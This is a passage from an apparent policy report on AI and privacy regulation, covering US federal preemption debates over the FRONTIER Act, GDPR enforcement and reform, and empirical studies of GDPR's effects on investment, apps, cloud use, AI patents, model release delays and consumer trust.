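| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, audits, outside verifiers, emergency orders | No end date | Sponsor rewriting it |
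| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unknown | Duty of care, power to block models | Unknown | No public text |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | As in July, subject to the new text | Unknown | Summary only |

The state laws stand for now. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House could pass a federal minimum standard, but the Senate would have to agree, and so would a president who has asked for as light a standard as possible.

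### Testing the ceiling and the floor

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a 1 December debate in Washington among three people with a stake in these bills. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective", but he wants one standard that firms can follow in all 50 states. He said some states require age checks while limiting the personal information firms could use for them, and that states may define AI products differently. He added that small firms bear the heaviest costs and may withdraw from some states.

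Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Butler agreed that a common standard had value but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Ordinary conflict rules could then settle direct clashes between state and federal law.

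Fiefia and the FRONTIER Act divide the work in much the same way. But the bill as introduced would block much of his proposal in Utah, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objected to a three-year preemption, the limit in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill introduced in July has no time limit, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

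The bill also does not address Schruers's examples well. Section 9 expressly preserves state laws that protect minors, including age verification, and does not standardise the definition of an AI product. The ranking vendor would gain almost nothing from the bill, because Colorado's letters and California's notices do not concern catastrophic risk. A ceiling broad enough to solve the problems Schruers describes would have to displace state laws on children, privacy and employment, and the 99 to 1 vote suggests that would be hard to pass.

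A broad ceiling would also remove a way of correcting mistakes. Colorado wrote an ambitious law, delayed it and replaced it, and the other 49 states didn't have to live with the first version. If Congress had made the same choice for the whole country, only Congress could have repaired it. Bullock similarly argues that nobody could have divided authority over electricity sensibly in its first decade, when power stations served only customers a few miles away. The present division came out of decades of statutes and court cases. He therefore recommends displacing only narrow categories of state law, and only after Congress has decided on its own policy for the same subject. He concedes that some bad state laws will take effect first and that firms will pay to comply with them.

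A federal floor keeps the states' freedom but leaves open who decides whether a state law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required employers to explain a rejection within 60 days and to let every applicant opt out of automated ranking. Colorado's law would be more protective on the first point, because it requires a letter within 30 days, but less protective on the second, because it has no opt-out. A court that compared the laws as a whole might uphold Colorado's or strike it down. If it compared them clause by clause, the vendor would have to follow a mixture of the two. The HIPAA rules list criteria for "more stringent", but lawyers still have to compare state and federal provisions one at a time.

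A federal floor also doesn't resolve conflicts between states that protect different things. One state might require strict age checks while another strictly limits the collection of identity documents. Both laws could exceed the federal minimum, and both would then remain in force. The conflict rules that Butler relies on resolve clashes between state and federal law, but not between two states.

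Whether a federal floor saves money depends on how many states exceed it. With the invented figures for the vendor, complying with a federal floor and the stricter laws of two out of six states would cost $102,000, compared with $165,000 for six separate state laws. If all six states exceeded the floor, the vendor would pay $186,000, because the floor would be a seventh set of rules.

### One EU regulation, many enforcers

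An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to put it into effect. Until 2018 the EU had a data protection directive, which each country turned into its own statute, so the law varied between countries. The GDPR removed much of that variation but still lets countries fill in some details. Each can choose an age between 13 and 16 from which children can consent to online services. Each can also write more specific rules on employees' data, and those rules directly affect the ranking tool.

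National authorities also enforce the GDPR differently. When a firm has offices in several member states, the authority in the country of its main office takes the lead and consults the others. This arrangement is called the one-stop shop. If the authorities disagree, the European Data Protection Board decides. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not telling people enough about how it used their data. Other authorities read the same articles very differently and objected. The Board sided with them on several points, and the Irish regulator raised the fine to €225 million.

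Firms with no office in the EU get no lead authority, which is why Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI had set up its Irish company. The Texas vendor is in the same position and could have to answer separately to the authority of each country where it has customers. Opening a Berlin office would give it one lead authority, but would also bring it directly under the GDPR. In November 2025 the EU adopted a procedural regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases and applies from April 2027. It will make the authorities faster, but they may still disagree.

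On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, some of which would make practice more uniform. Each national authority now keeps its own list of activities that require a data protection impact assessment. The proposal would replace these with EU-wide lists and add a common template. Firms would also report data breaches through a single portal, only when the risk to people is high, and within 96 hours instead of 72. Another change would confirm that developing AI can be a "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. This would clarify the vendor's position if it wanted to train on old applications.

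The most disputed change is to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a firm that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another firm could. If the Munich employer replaced names with codes before sending CVs to Texas, the file might be personal data for the employer but not for the vendor. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject this change, but supported the common templates and the new breach rules. The European Parliament and the Council passed the parallel changes to the AI Act in July 2026 but had not yet adopted the GDPR changes, so firms should plan for the current GDPR text.

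### Accepting another country's checks

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country keeps its rules but accepts checks by the other's inspectors or laboratories. A manufacturer can then have its product checked at home against the foreign rules. Under the EU AI Act, testing bodies from a country that has such an agreement with the EU could do the work of the EU's own approved bodies.

Such an agreement would not help the ranking vendor, because providers of recruitment tools assess their own systems and need no outside body. It would help makers of AI for medical devices, who often need one. Such agreements also take a long time to work. In 1998 the US and the EU agreed to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but they had to renegotiate the arrangement in 2017, and the US regulator did not recognise every member state's inspectors until 2019. Each side first had to be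 convinced that the other's inspectors were as good as its own.

A bolder version accepts the other country's rules as well as its checks. Goods lawfully sold in one EU country can generally be sold in the others, unless there is a strong public reason against it. If US states did the same for AI, a vendor that complied with Colorado's act could sell in California without also complying with California's regulations. Firms could then choose the state with the weakest law, so governments usually insist on similar protection first. California's acceptance of risk assessments written for other laws is a cautious step towards recognizing other states' rules.

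### Shared technical standards

A technical standard describes how to do something, such as test a model or document its training data, and a firm can follow the same standard under several laws. At the December panel, Schruers suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to define what an AI audit measures. ISO already has a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and an outside auditor can certify that a firm follows it.

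The legal value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on each jurisdiction's law. In the EU, a firm that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A standard has this status only if the European Commission requested it from the European standards bodies and published a reference to it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have that status, and it mainly covers risks to the organisation's aims, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Colorado's 2024 act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a model for the risk programme it required, but the certificate lost most of its legal value there when the legislature dropped that requirement in 2026.

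Standards also can't settle political choices. A common test for bias would let the vendor run one set of experiments for Munich and Denver, but an engineering committee can't decide whether a rejected applicant deserves a letter within 30 days. Audits have a further weakness because, as Fiefia described, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would address this for the largest developers by licensing verifiers and requiring them to disclose their funding, but a vendor of recruitment software would have to rely on whatever its customers and their regulators will accept.

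## What privacy law has done to investment and innovation

The ranking vendor would still have to pay for compliance even if every government adopted the same rules. Critics of strict privacy law worry less about these costs than about the law preventing products from being built and companies from being funded. The GDPR is a good test of this worry because it began to apply across the whole EU on one day in May 2018. Economists have compared European firms with others before and after that date, mostly using data that ends by 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

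### How privacy law could slow innovation or help it

A new product needs data, staff time and money, and the GDPR can make all of them scarcer. The vendor wants to train its next model on old applications, but the law requires a legal basis for that and limits the reuse of data for new purposes. Removing names and other identifying details first may make the data less useful. Compliance work takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, as the fixed-cost model showed, and a firm can drop a project because nobody has time to write its risk assessment. Investors who can't tell whether a start-up's product is lawful have to allow for a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or for the cost of rebuilding the product.

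The law can also help. It creates customers for software that records consent or finds every copy of a person's file. It also pushes firms to organise their data. An employer that must delete an applicant's records on request has to know where they are, and the same inventory makes it easier to build an AI system on them. The law also made national rules more alike, so a firm can plan a product for many countries at once. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein add that the right to move one's data between services might help new competitors, but the two studies they found on its use suggest that very few people exercise it.

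### Difference-in-differences in four cells

Most of the evidence comes from difference-in-differences, the method economists also used to study Italy's block on ChatGPT. These invented figures show how it works for a law that covers EU start-ups but not American ones.

| | Deals in the year before the law | Deals in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU start-ups | 400 | 420 | +5% |
| US start-ups | 500 | 700 | +40% |

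In this literature, "fewer" often means fewer than expected from the comparison. For example, if EU deals had grown by 40%, as US deals did, there would have been 560. There were 420, so an economist would report that the law cut EU deals by 25%, even though investors signed 20 more deals in the EU than the year before.

The 25% measures the law's effect only if EU and US deals would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers check that the two groups moved together before the law, but they can't check whether that would have continued. If American start-ups had a boom of their own after May 2018, the 25% would include the resulting gap even though the GDPR didn't cause it. The estimate also exaggerates Europe's loss when an investor turns down a Munich start-up and funds one in Denver instead, because the switch both lowers the EU count and raises the US count. It could instead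 understate the loss, because the GDPR also binds American firms with European customers and may have reduced US deals.

### Venture deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, counted venture capital deals from July 2017 to September 2018 in Crunchbase, a database of technology start-ups. In the four months after the GDPR began to apply, they found 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU relative to the US, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

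The 2021 version, which is the one people usually cite, covers January 2014 to April 2019 and adds a second database. According to the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2021), the number of monthly deals for EU ventures fell 26.1% relative to American ones. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data, 34% for early-stage deals and 30.3% for firms up to three years old. Deals for consumer products dropped after the EU adopted the law in April 2016, while deals for business products dropped only once it began to apply.

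One would expect that pattern if the law were the cause, because young consumer firms that depend on data were the most exposed to it. But an American technology boom would have favoured the same firms. The result was similar when the researchers compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the US, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. The effect was largest in the first six months, and the data ends less than a year after the law began to apply, so it is unclear whether the loss lasted. Martin and von Grafenstein note that total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, then shrank.

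The current version of a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a triple difference to examine which investors pulled back. It calculates the EU–US difference-in-differences for industries that depend heavily on data, then subtracts the equivalent estimate for industries that depend on it less. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups alike, such as a change in the exchange rate. The paper finds a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds in the data-heavy European industries that had American investors but no European ones.

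American investors also became less likely to fund a round alone or to lead one, which usually means putting in the most money and doing most of the checking. The lead investors in completed rounds were based closer to the start-ups than before. These changes fit the idea that legal risk was the problem, since an investor in California is worse placed than one in Munich to judge whether a product will satisfy a German regulator. However, a triple difference does not remove the effect of a boom that favoured data-heavy American industries in particular, as the AI boom did.

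Older figures from the same project still circulate. An April 2025 draft by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported 20.6% fewer EU deals led by American investors and 13.2% less money in those deals, while the estimated falls among European investors could not be distinguished from zero. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of that draft, put the loss at about $1.6 billion a year and reported that the decline in American investment eased over time. The 19.2% is the better figure to cite, as a relative fall in one kind of funding round, not in European venture capital as a whole.

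Wagman, who worked on both the 2021 study and the later project, received support from Data Catalyst, a policy research group with a stake in data policy, as did Jia. This funding is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the result, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### The apps that left Google Play

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR began to apply, and the number of new apps entering it then fell by 47.2%.

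Even if most of the missing apps were worthless, the fall in launches also removed future hits, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. In the researchers' data, the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually cut the value that users get from apps by 32%.

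A more basic problem is that the study has no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that apps exempt from the GDPR are hard to find because the law applies beyond the EU. The study therefore compares the store before and after May 2018, so anything else that affected the store that year would look like an effect of the law.

In a reply to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed to another possible cause. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and then removed apps whose developers had not updated them, in the store's first large clear-out in ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR began to apply. Apple's store, whose developers are also bound by the GDPR, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law began to apply, roughly the rate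 at which it had already been shrinking. Europe also supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so most developers who found the GDPR too expensive could have left Europe without closing their apps.

Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the exits, but the Oxford group argues that Janßen's team missed this one. The objection mainly weakens the exit figure, because a purge of old apps doesn't directly explain why developers launched half as many new ones. The Oxford group suggests that stricter review and a new search ranking may have caused that drop, but it didn't measure the effect of either, so the cause is still unclear.

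Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and these results don't depend on Google's behaviour. One in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether, but it still suggests a real effect, probably much smaller than the headline figures.

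### Stored data and computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from one of the largest cloud computing companies, which show how much storage and processing power each customer used. It compares firms that operated only in Europe with American firms in the same industry that had used the cloud about as much before the GDPR. The sample had 37,304 firms, and the two groups' use had moved together until 2018. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the European firms were storing 25.7% less data and using 15.4% less computing than the American firms, after adjusting for earlier differences between the groups.

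The researchers then estimated what this cost. They treated the GDPR as a tax on holding data and calculated how large the tax must have been to make firms change their mix of data and computing as they did. They estimated it at 22.4% on average and 28.1% for software firms. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total production costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software, or €18.1 billion a year across all the EU firms in the industries they studied. In the February 2026 revision, the results hold when the researchers leave out firms with several cloud suppliers or look only at start-ups. The results don't cover multinationals, which the study excluded and which could have moved their data elsewhere. One of the four researchers works for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing.

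Martin and von Grafenstein reject this study as evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data. The law regulates all processing of personal data, including computation, so they see no reason for storage to have become more expensive relative to computing. If they are right, the shift between the two can't be used to measure the size of the "tax". This objection undermines the 22.4% estimate but not the falls of 25.7% and 15.4%, which the researchers observed directly. One possible reply is that firms do have a reason to store less, because every extra file they hold is one more they could lose in a data breach.

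Their other objections do affect the observed falls. The largest falls were among manufacturers, who hold less personal data than software or service firms do. American investment in AI, which uses a great deal of cloud computing, more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. Comparing firms within the same industry doesn't remove this difference if American manufacturers adopted AI faster than European ones. European firms' demand for cloud computing quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand grew faster, as in the invented table.

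It is also unclear how much innovation the missing data would have produced. The GDPR requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. If the Munich employer deletes rejected applications after six months instead of keeping them indefinitely, it stores less data without giving up a new product. In the cloud records, this looks the same as an abandoned project, because they show how much data a firm stores but not what the data is.

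Company accounts also point to a modest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Frey and Presidente's study of firms worldwide found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales. It adds that these studies don't show a privacy benefit large enough to justify the cost, because firms' accounts don't record privacy benefits. For example, an applicant benefits when their file isn't leaked, but that benefit doesn't appear as company income.

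### Start-ups and what firms report

Martin, Blind and two colleagues studied start-ups in 2019 and found that the GDPR led some to abandon products and others to build tools that help companies comply. Martin and von Grafenstein trace an industry of compliance software, including several start-ups worth more than $1 billion, to the GDPR. Most of the leading firms are American, because European demand was small and split between countries, while large American companies were buying such tools to meet European rules.

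Difference-in-differences comparisons of Europe and the United States can make innovation that the GDPR caused look like evidence that the law harms innovation. When the GDPR leads an investor to fund a compliance start-up in Atlanta, the deal counts as American growth and makes Europe's relative loss look bigger. The deal would still be a loss of sorts for European policymakers, who presumably hoped the law would benefit European firms.

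In a survey by ZEW, a German economic research institute, 35% of German firms said in 2019 that the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said that it had made innovation easier, and 40% saw no effect. Blind, Niebel and Rammer compared these answers with the firms' sales and found that total innovation had not fallen up to 2020, but its composition had changed. Sales of products that were new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8%, while sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9%.

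Blind and his colleagues think that the law made firms reorganise their data and notice ways to improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms changed their products only to comply, and that the statistics counted these changes as innovation even though customers would not pay more for them. Their reading better explains why firms that complained that the GDPR hampered innovation also sold 1.6% more of these improved products. This combination suggests that the firms didn't value the improvements much.

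Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, reports much more dramatic results. Each year since 2020, between 56% and 100% of the firms it surveyed have said that the GDPR made an innovation project fail, or stopped them from trying one, in the previous 12 months. In 2019 the figure was 14%. A figure of 100% probably reflects the wording of the question or the mood of the respondents as much as the number of lost projects.

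Both surveys show a rise in complaints that the GDPR holds back AI. In ZEW's survey, 24% of firms in the information economy said in 2024 that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. In Bitkom's, the share of firms who said that it obstructed AI rose from 34% to 52% within about two years. Some of this rise must come from the spread of AI itself, because the GDPR could not have hindered AI use in 2020 at firms that had no plans to use it. Of the firms that reported obstruction to Bitkom, 44% also said that the GDPR gave them legal certainty.

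Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has, on balance, a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, though they had expected to find little effect. Germany's research ministry partly funded their review, and they thank Blind and Rammer for comments on a draft. Because they rejected the app and cloud studies, they rely heavily on surveys and the venture results. They disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, wants the law to restrict data less. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the text already allows most research and blames uncertainty about its meaning and a very cautious compliance culture in Germany.

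### Bradford's argument that Europe's gap has other causes

Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, disputes that regulation explains why Europe has produced so few large technology companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she blames older weaknesses, including a fragmented market, thin capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a poor record of attracting foreign talent. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), she considers it too simple to blame the gap on the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act.

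The size of the gap supports her. According to the April 2025 draft by Jia and colleagues, venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the US. Since 2013 America has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. Even if the GDPR had removed 26% of all the money invested in EU ventures for the whole decade, investment without the law would have been about 0.27% of GDP, still well under half the American level. The real effect on the average must be smaller, because the law applied for only part of that time. American venture funds have also raised roughly $800 billion more than European ones since 2013, so the estimated loss of $1.6 billion a year in American investment is small by comparison.

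But the causes Bradford identifies can't by themselves explain the venture results. Europe's languages and bankruptcy laws were the same in June 2018 as in April, and difference-in-differences subtracts anything that stays the same. The venture studies measure whether the gap widened when the GDPR took effect, while Bradford asks why the gap existed. The GDPR could have widened it without being the main reason that Europe lags.

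Europe has long lacked America's large funds, and this mattered more once investors became excited about AI around 2018, so Europe would probably have fallen behind even without the GDPR. The comparison with the rest of the world only partly rules out this explanation, because that group presumably includes China, which also had an AI boom. The triple difference does little to separate the GDPR's effect from the boom's, because the boom was strongest in the industries that depend on data. The venture studies are therefore reasonable evidence that the GDPR put investors off at first, but weaker evidence of how much.

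### Studies of AI patents

A few recent studies measure AI directly. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, counted 559,962 AI patents from 48 countries in US Patent Office data for 2000 to 2019. They found that the number of AI patents EU countries produced each year fell 10.8% relative to the comparison countries.

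The researchers date the effect from 2011, when they say the EU announced its reform, but the European Commission did not publish its proposal until January 2012, and the law did not apply until 2018. The present wave of AI research also took off in the early 2010s, led by the US, which is in the comparison group. That could easily explain a gap that opened in 2011. The researchers report that an effect also appears if they use 2016 or 2018, but the gap already existed by then, so the later dates aren't an independent test.

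VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) describes a study of patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Applicants with more business in the EU moved away from AI that needs large amounts of data and towards methods that need less, such as training on artificial data. Martin and von Grafenstein report that patents for data-saving AI rose by 1.6%, those for data-intensive AI fell by 1.5%, and EU firms' AI patents overall fell by 1.1%. The 1.1% fall is about a tenth of the one that Yoon and colleagues found.

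*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis at Lund University, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant effect on the number or type of AI patents. A study of five countries could easily miss an effect of 1%. Israel is also a doubtful comparison, and Yoon and colleagues excluded it because its privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR.

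The estimates range from zero to nearly 11%, and the larger one depends on a questionable date. Patents are also an imperfect measure of AI innovation, because companies can release new models without patenting them and often keep their training methods secret.

### Models that reached Europe late

The most direct evidence on today's AI is about when products reached the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

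The researchers tentatively judged regulation to be the most likely reason for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially for training on personal data, and models that handled images, sound or video had more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

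These attributions rest on public sources, often the companies' own statements, which can mislead, as Apple's did. In nine cases, GovAI found a more ordinary main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The EU and the UK have broadly the same data protection law, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, much of the delay came from uncertainty about the law, which supports von Grafenstein's diagnosis more than Martin's. The fall in delays over time fits this explanation. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

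GovAI measured when companies released models, not how many people or firms used them, although Euronews (2026) reported the study under the claim that EU data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption". Europeans also lost little access to leading models. Only Claude 3 Opus reached the EU late, with its web version arriving 71 days after the American release, and European developers could build on the model from the first day. GovAI suggests that by mid-2026 American national security controls may have been a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation, since export rules had led Anthropic to withdraw some of its models.

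### How far the older findings apply to AI

Most of the older studies concern firms that relied on advertising or on tracking their users, and these firms found ways to adjust. On European news sites, the average number of tracking files from outside companies fell from about 87 per visitor to 32 when the GDPR began to apply, then rose to 58. Websites could ask visitors for consent, and they designed the requests to encourage visitors to agree.

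A company that trains a language model on public text can't get consent from the people mentioned in it, because it has no contact with them. It has to rely on another legal ground, usually its own "legitimate interest", and persuade a regulator that its safeguards are good enough. The GDPR left advertising firms with somewhat less data, but a model developer may have no lawful way to train on European data until the regulator agrees, after which it can use nearly all of it. Meta's year of delay is therefore a better guide to how the law affects such a developer than the 26% fall in stored data.

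Unlike either of these, the ranking vendor depends on files that its customers hold about other people, and the evidence suggests that such data is the hardest to get. When one well-known company asked its customers to renew their consent, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data with other firms. An established recruitment company with its own archive of applications could train a model much more easily than a new vendor that had to borrow an archive.

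Venture deals are also only an input to innovation. Europe may have lost very little if investors dropped its weakest start-ups in 2018, but a great deal if they turned down a future market leader. A count of deals treats these cases alike. If investors can't tell in advance which start-ups will succeed, the deals they dropped may include future market leaders. The app study shows that app developers are bad at predicting success, but it doesn't show that investors are equally bad at it.

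Some large firms seem to have gained from the GDPR. Cao and Kretschmer, whose work Martin and von Grafenstein review, found that American financial companies with more business in Europe invested more in AI, and earned more from it, five years after the law began to apply. They argue that the law forced these companies to organize their data, which AI requires anyway. The sample had only 11 companies, all rich and free to use their American data under looser rules.

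In medicine, where better AI might do the most good, researchers complain about privacy law but have measured little of its effect. A Scandinavian team reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. But in Finland, where researchers had long used national health registers, a study found that a 2020 Finnish law on reusing health data had reduced this research and the GDPR had not. Hospitals in the Netherlands and Austria also seem to share patient data more easily than German hospitals do under the same EU regulation. When developers of medical AI blame the GDPR for a lack of training data, the cause may be a national law or a hospital's cautious legal advice.

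## Whether privacy law makes customers trust a service

Defenders of strict privacy law accept that it costs firms money but argue that firms earn some of it back. They say the law makes firms handle personal data more carefully, and that people who notice this trust the firms more and so use their services more or share more data. If so, the ranking vendor could recover part of its compliance costs from employers and applicants who feel safer.

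The argument depends on all four steps, and customers can drop out at each one. In an invented example, a law makes every firm in a market improve its privacy practices, half the customers notice, a fifth of those trust the firms more, and a quarter of those buy more as a result. The law then changes what 2.5% of customers buy. Most research on the real figures covers the GDPR and websites, and the evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the later ones.

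### What firms changed

A tracker is software on a web page that records what visitors do, often across many sites, for purposes such as advertising or measuring traffic. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) counted the trackers on 294 publishers' sites from May 2017 to December 2019. They used difference-in-differences to compare EU publishers, which had to follow the GDPR, with publishers elsewhere.

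The number of trackers grew in both groups, but more slowly in the EU. The researchers estimate that the GDPR left each EU publisher with about four fewer trackers than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of 14.79%. That implies about 27 trackers without the law. The reduction was largest among intrusive trackers that collect and share personal data. The number of advertising trackers changed little, and the number of traffic-analysis trackers fell only slightly.

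The true effect could be larger than 14.79%, because the GDPR also binds publishers outside the EU that have EU readers. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022), a study of news and media sites, found that American sites reacted to the law and that the early fall in tracking on EU sites reversed after several months. This reversal is compatible with the 14.79% estimate, since a site can return to its old level of tracking and still have fewer trackers than it would have had without the law.

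Visitors can't see how many trackers a site would have had without the GDPR. Someone who inspected a typical EU publisher's site in 2017 and again in 2019 would have found more trackers, and would have had no reason to think that the law had helped.

AI services are even harder to observe. Anyone with the right tool can count the trackers on a web page, but nobody outside the ranking vendor can see whether it deletes old CVs on time or keeps them out of its training data. Applicants therefore cannot tell whether the vendor follows the law.

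### Whether people noticed

In summer 2024 Cisco (2024) asked more than 2,600 adults in 12 countries whether they were aware of their country's privacy laws, and 53% said yes, up from 36% in 2019. The share ranged from 81% in China and 73% in France to 26% in Australia. It was 65% among people aged 18 to 24 and 24% among those over 75. Some people also use the rights these laws give them. In the survey, 36% said they had asked an organisation about the data it held on them, up from 24% two years earlier.

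Surveys can easily overstate awareness of this kind. A 2018 German survey asked people whether they had heard of the GDPR and then asked them to describe its aims. In 3,793 of the 6,258 responses, collected over three rounds, people claimed to have heard of the law, but a third of those responses (1,250) showed no real understanding of it. That leaves 41% of all responses in which people had heard of the GDPR and could say something of substance about it. If Cisco's respondents exaggerated to the same degree, the share who knew about the law would fall from 53% to little more than a third.

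*GDPR* (2024), a study of how workers see the law, cites a three-year consumer study, which concluded in 2021 that the GDPR had not significantly affected people's awareness or their control over their data. It also cites evidence that cookie notices made people feel both more powerful and more at risk. So noticing the law does not necessarily reassure people. For example, a notice listing 200 companies that would receive a visitor's data may inform her but make her less willing to stay on the site.

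Cisco reports that 81% of people who knew about their privacy laws felt able to protect their data, compared with 44% of those who didn't. In *Unlocking the Privacy Advantage to Build Trust in the Age of AI*, a 2025 blog post, Cisco's chief privacy officer, Harvey Jang, treats this as proof that awareness can "significantly boost consumer confidence and spending".

The survey can't show that awareness of privacy law makes people more confident that they can protect themselves. It surveyed people at a single point in time, and those who care about privacy are likely both to read about the law and to adjust their settings, so their interest could explain both their awareness and their confidence. Age could also explain both, since younger respondents were more aware of the laws and more confident. The comparison doesn't measure spending, and feeling able to protect oneself is not the same as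 trusting a firm. Someone who rejects all cookies and never gives her real date of birth may feel safe because she relies on firms as little as possible.

### Whether trust rose

A better test took place in Germany around the time the GDPR began to apply. *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* (Keusch, 2019) contains the data, which come from the same survey that asked people to describe the law. The researchers questioned 2,095 adults between 14 and 22 April 2018, about a month before the law applied, then 2,046 in late July and early August, and 2,117 between 29 October and 11 November. Because 1,269 people took part in all three rounds, the researchers could follow how the same person's views changed.

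Respondents rated how much they trusted Google, Facebook, Germany's Federal Statistical Office and university researchers with personal data. In this research, trust means expecting an organisation to behave in a certain way, such as using the data internally and not passing it on. If the law worked as its defenders expect, trust should have risen after May, particularly among people who knew about the law.

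The archive entry for *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* also describes an experiment in the third round. Some respondents read extracts from the GDPR, and others read extracts from the rules on what airlines owe passengers for delays or denied boarding. Everyone then rated their trust in Google and Facebook again. Both groups had read about legal rights against large companies, so a difference in their ratings would have come from what the GDPR says about data.

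Neither the survey nor the experiment supported the idea that the GDPR had raised trust. The researchers also looked separately at people who owned many digital devices and people who owned few, and found no evidence that the law mattered more to either group.

This result has several limitations. The last round ended less than six months after the law began to apply, well before fines such as the €225 million penalty against WhatsApp in 2021 could have persuaded people that misusing data is expensive. Reading a short extract is also a weak substitute for living under a law for years. The respondents came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and smartphone ownership, and were not a random sample of Germans.

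On the other hand, the timing should have favoured the law, because the first round came a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Any natural recovery in trust from that low point would have made the GDPR look effective in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the researchers still found no benefit.

In a later survey that *GDPR* cites, 68% of people said their trust in the organisations holding their personal information had stayed the same over the past year, 23% said it had fallen, and 9% said it had risen. These answers can't isolate the law's effect, because breaches and scandals in the same year would also have influenced people. But they show that trust was not rising steadily as people got used to the GDPR.

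Other research is more favourable. *Evaluating the Effects of Digital Privacy Regulations on User Trust* (2024) cites Kira, who concludes that strong rules such as the GDPR can increase trust by protecting data better and making organisations more open. It also cites an experiment suggesting that a proposed GDPR label, a short standard summary of how an online shop handles data, could significantly raise buyers' confidence. But the literature as a whole is divided. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, also found evidence that people distrust the GDPR and its institutions as guardians of their data.

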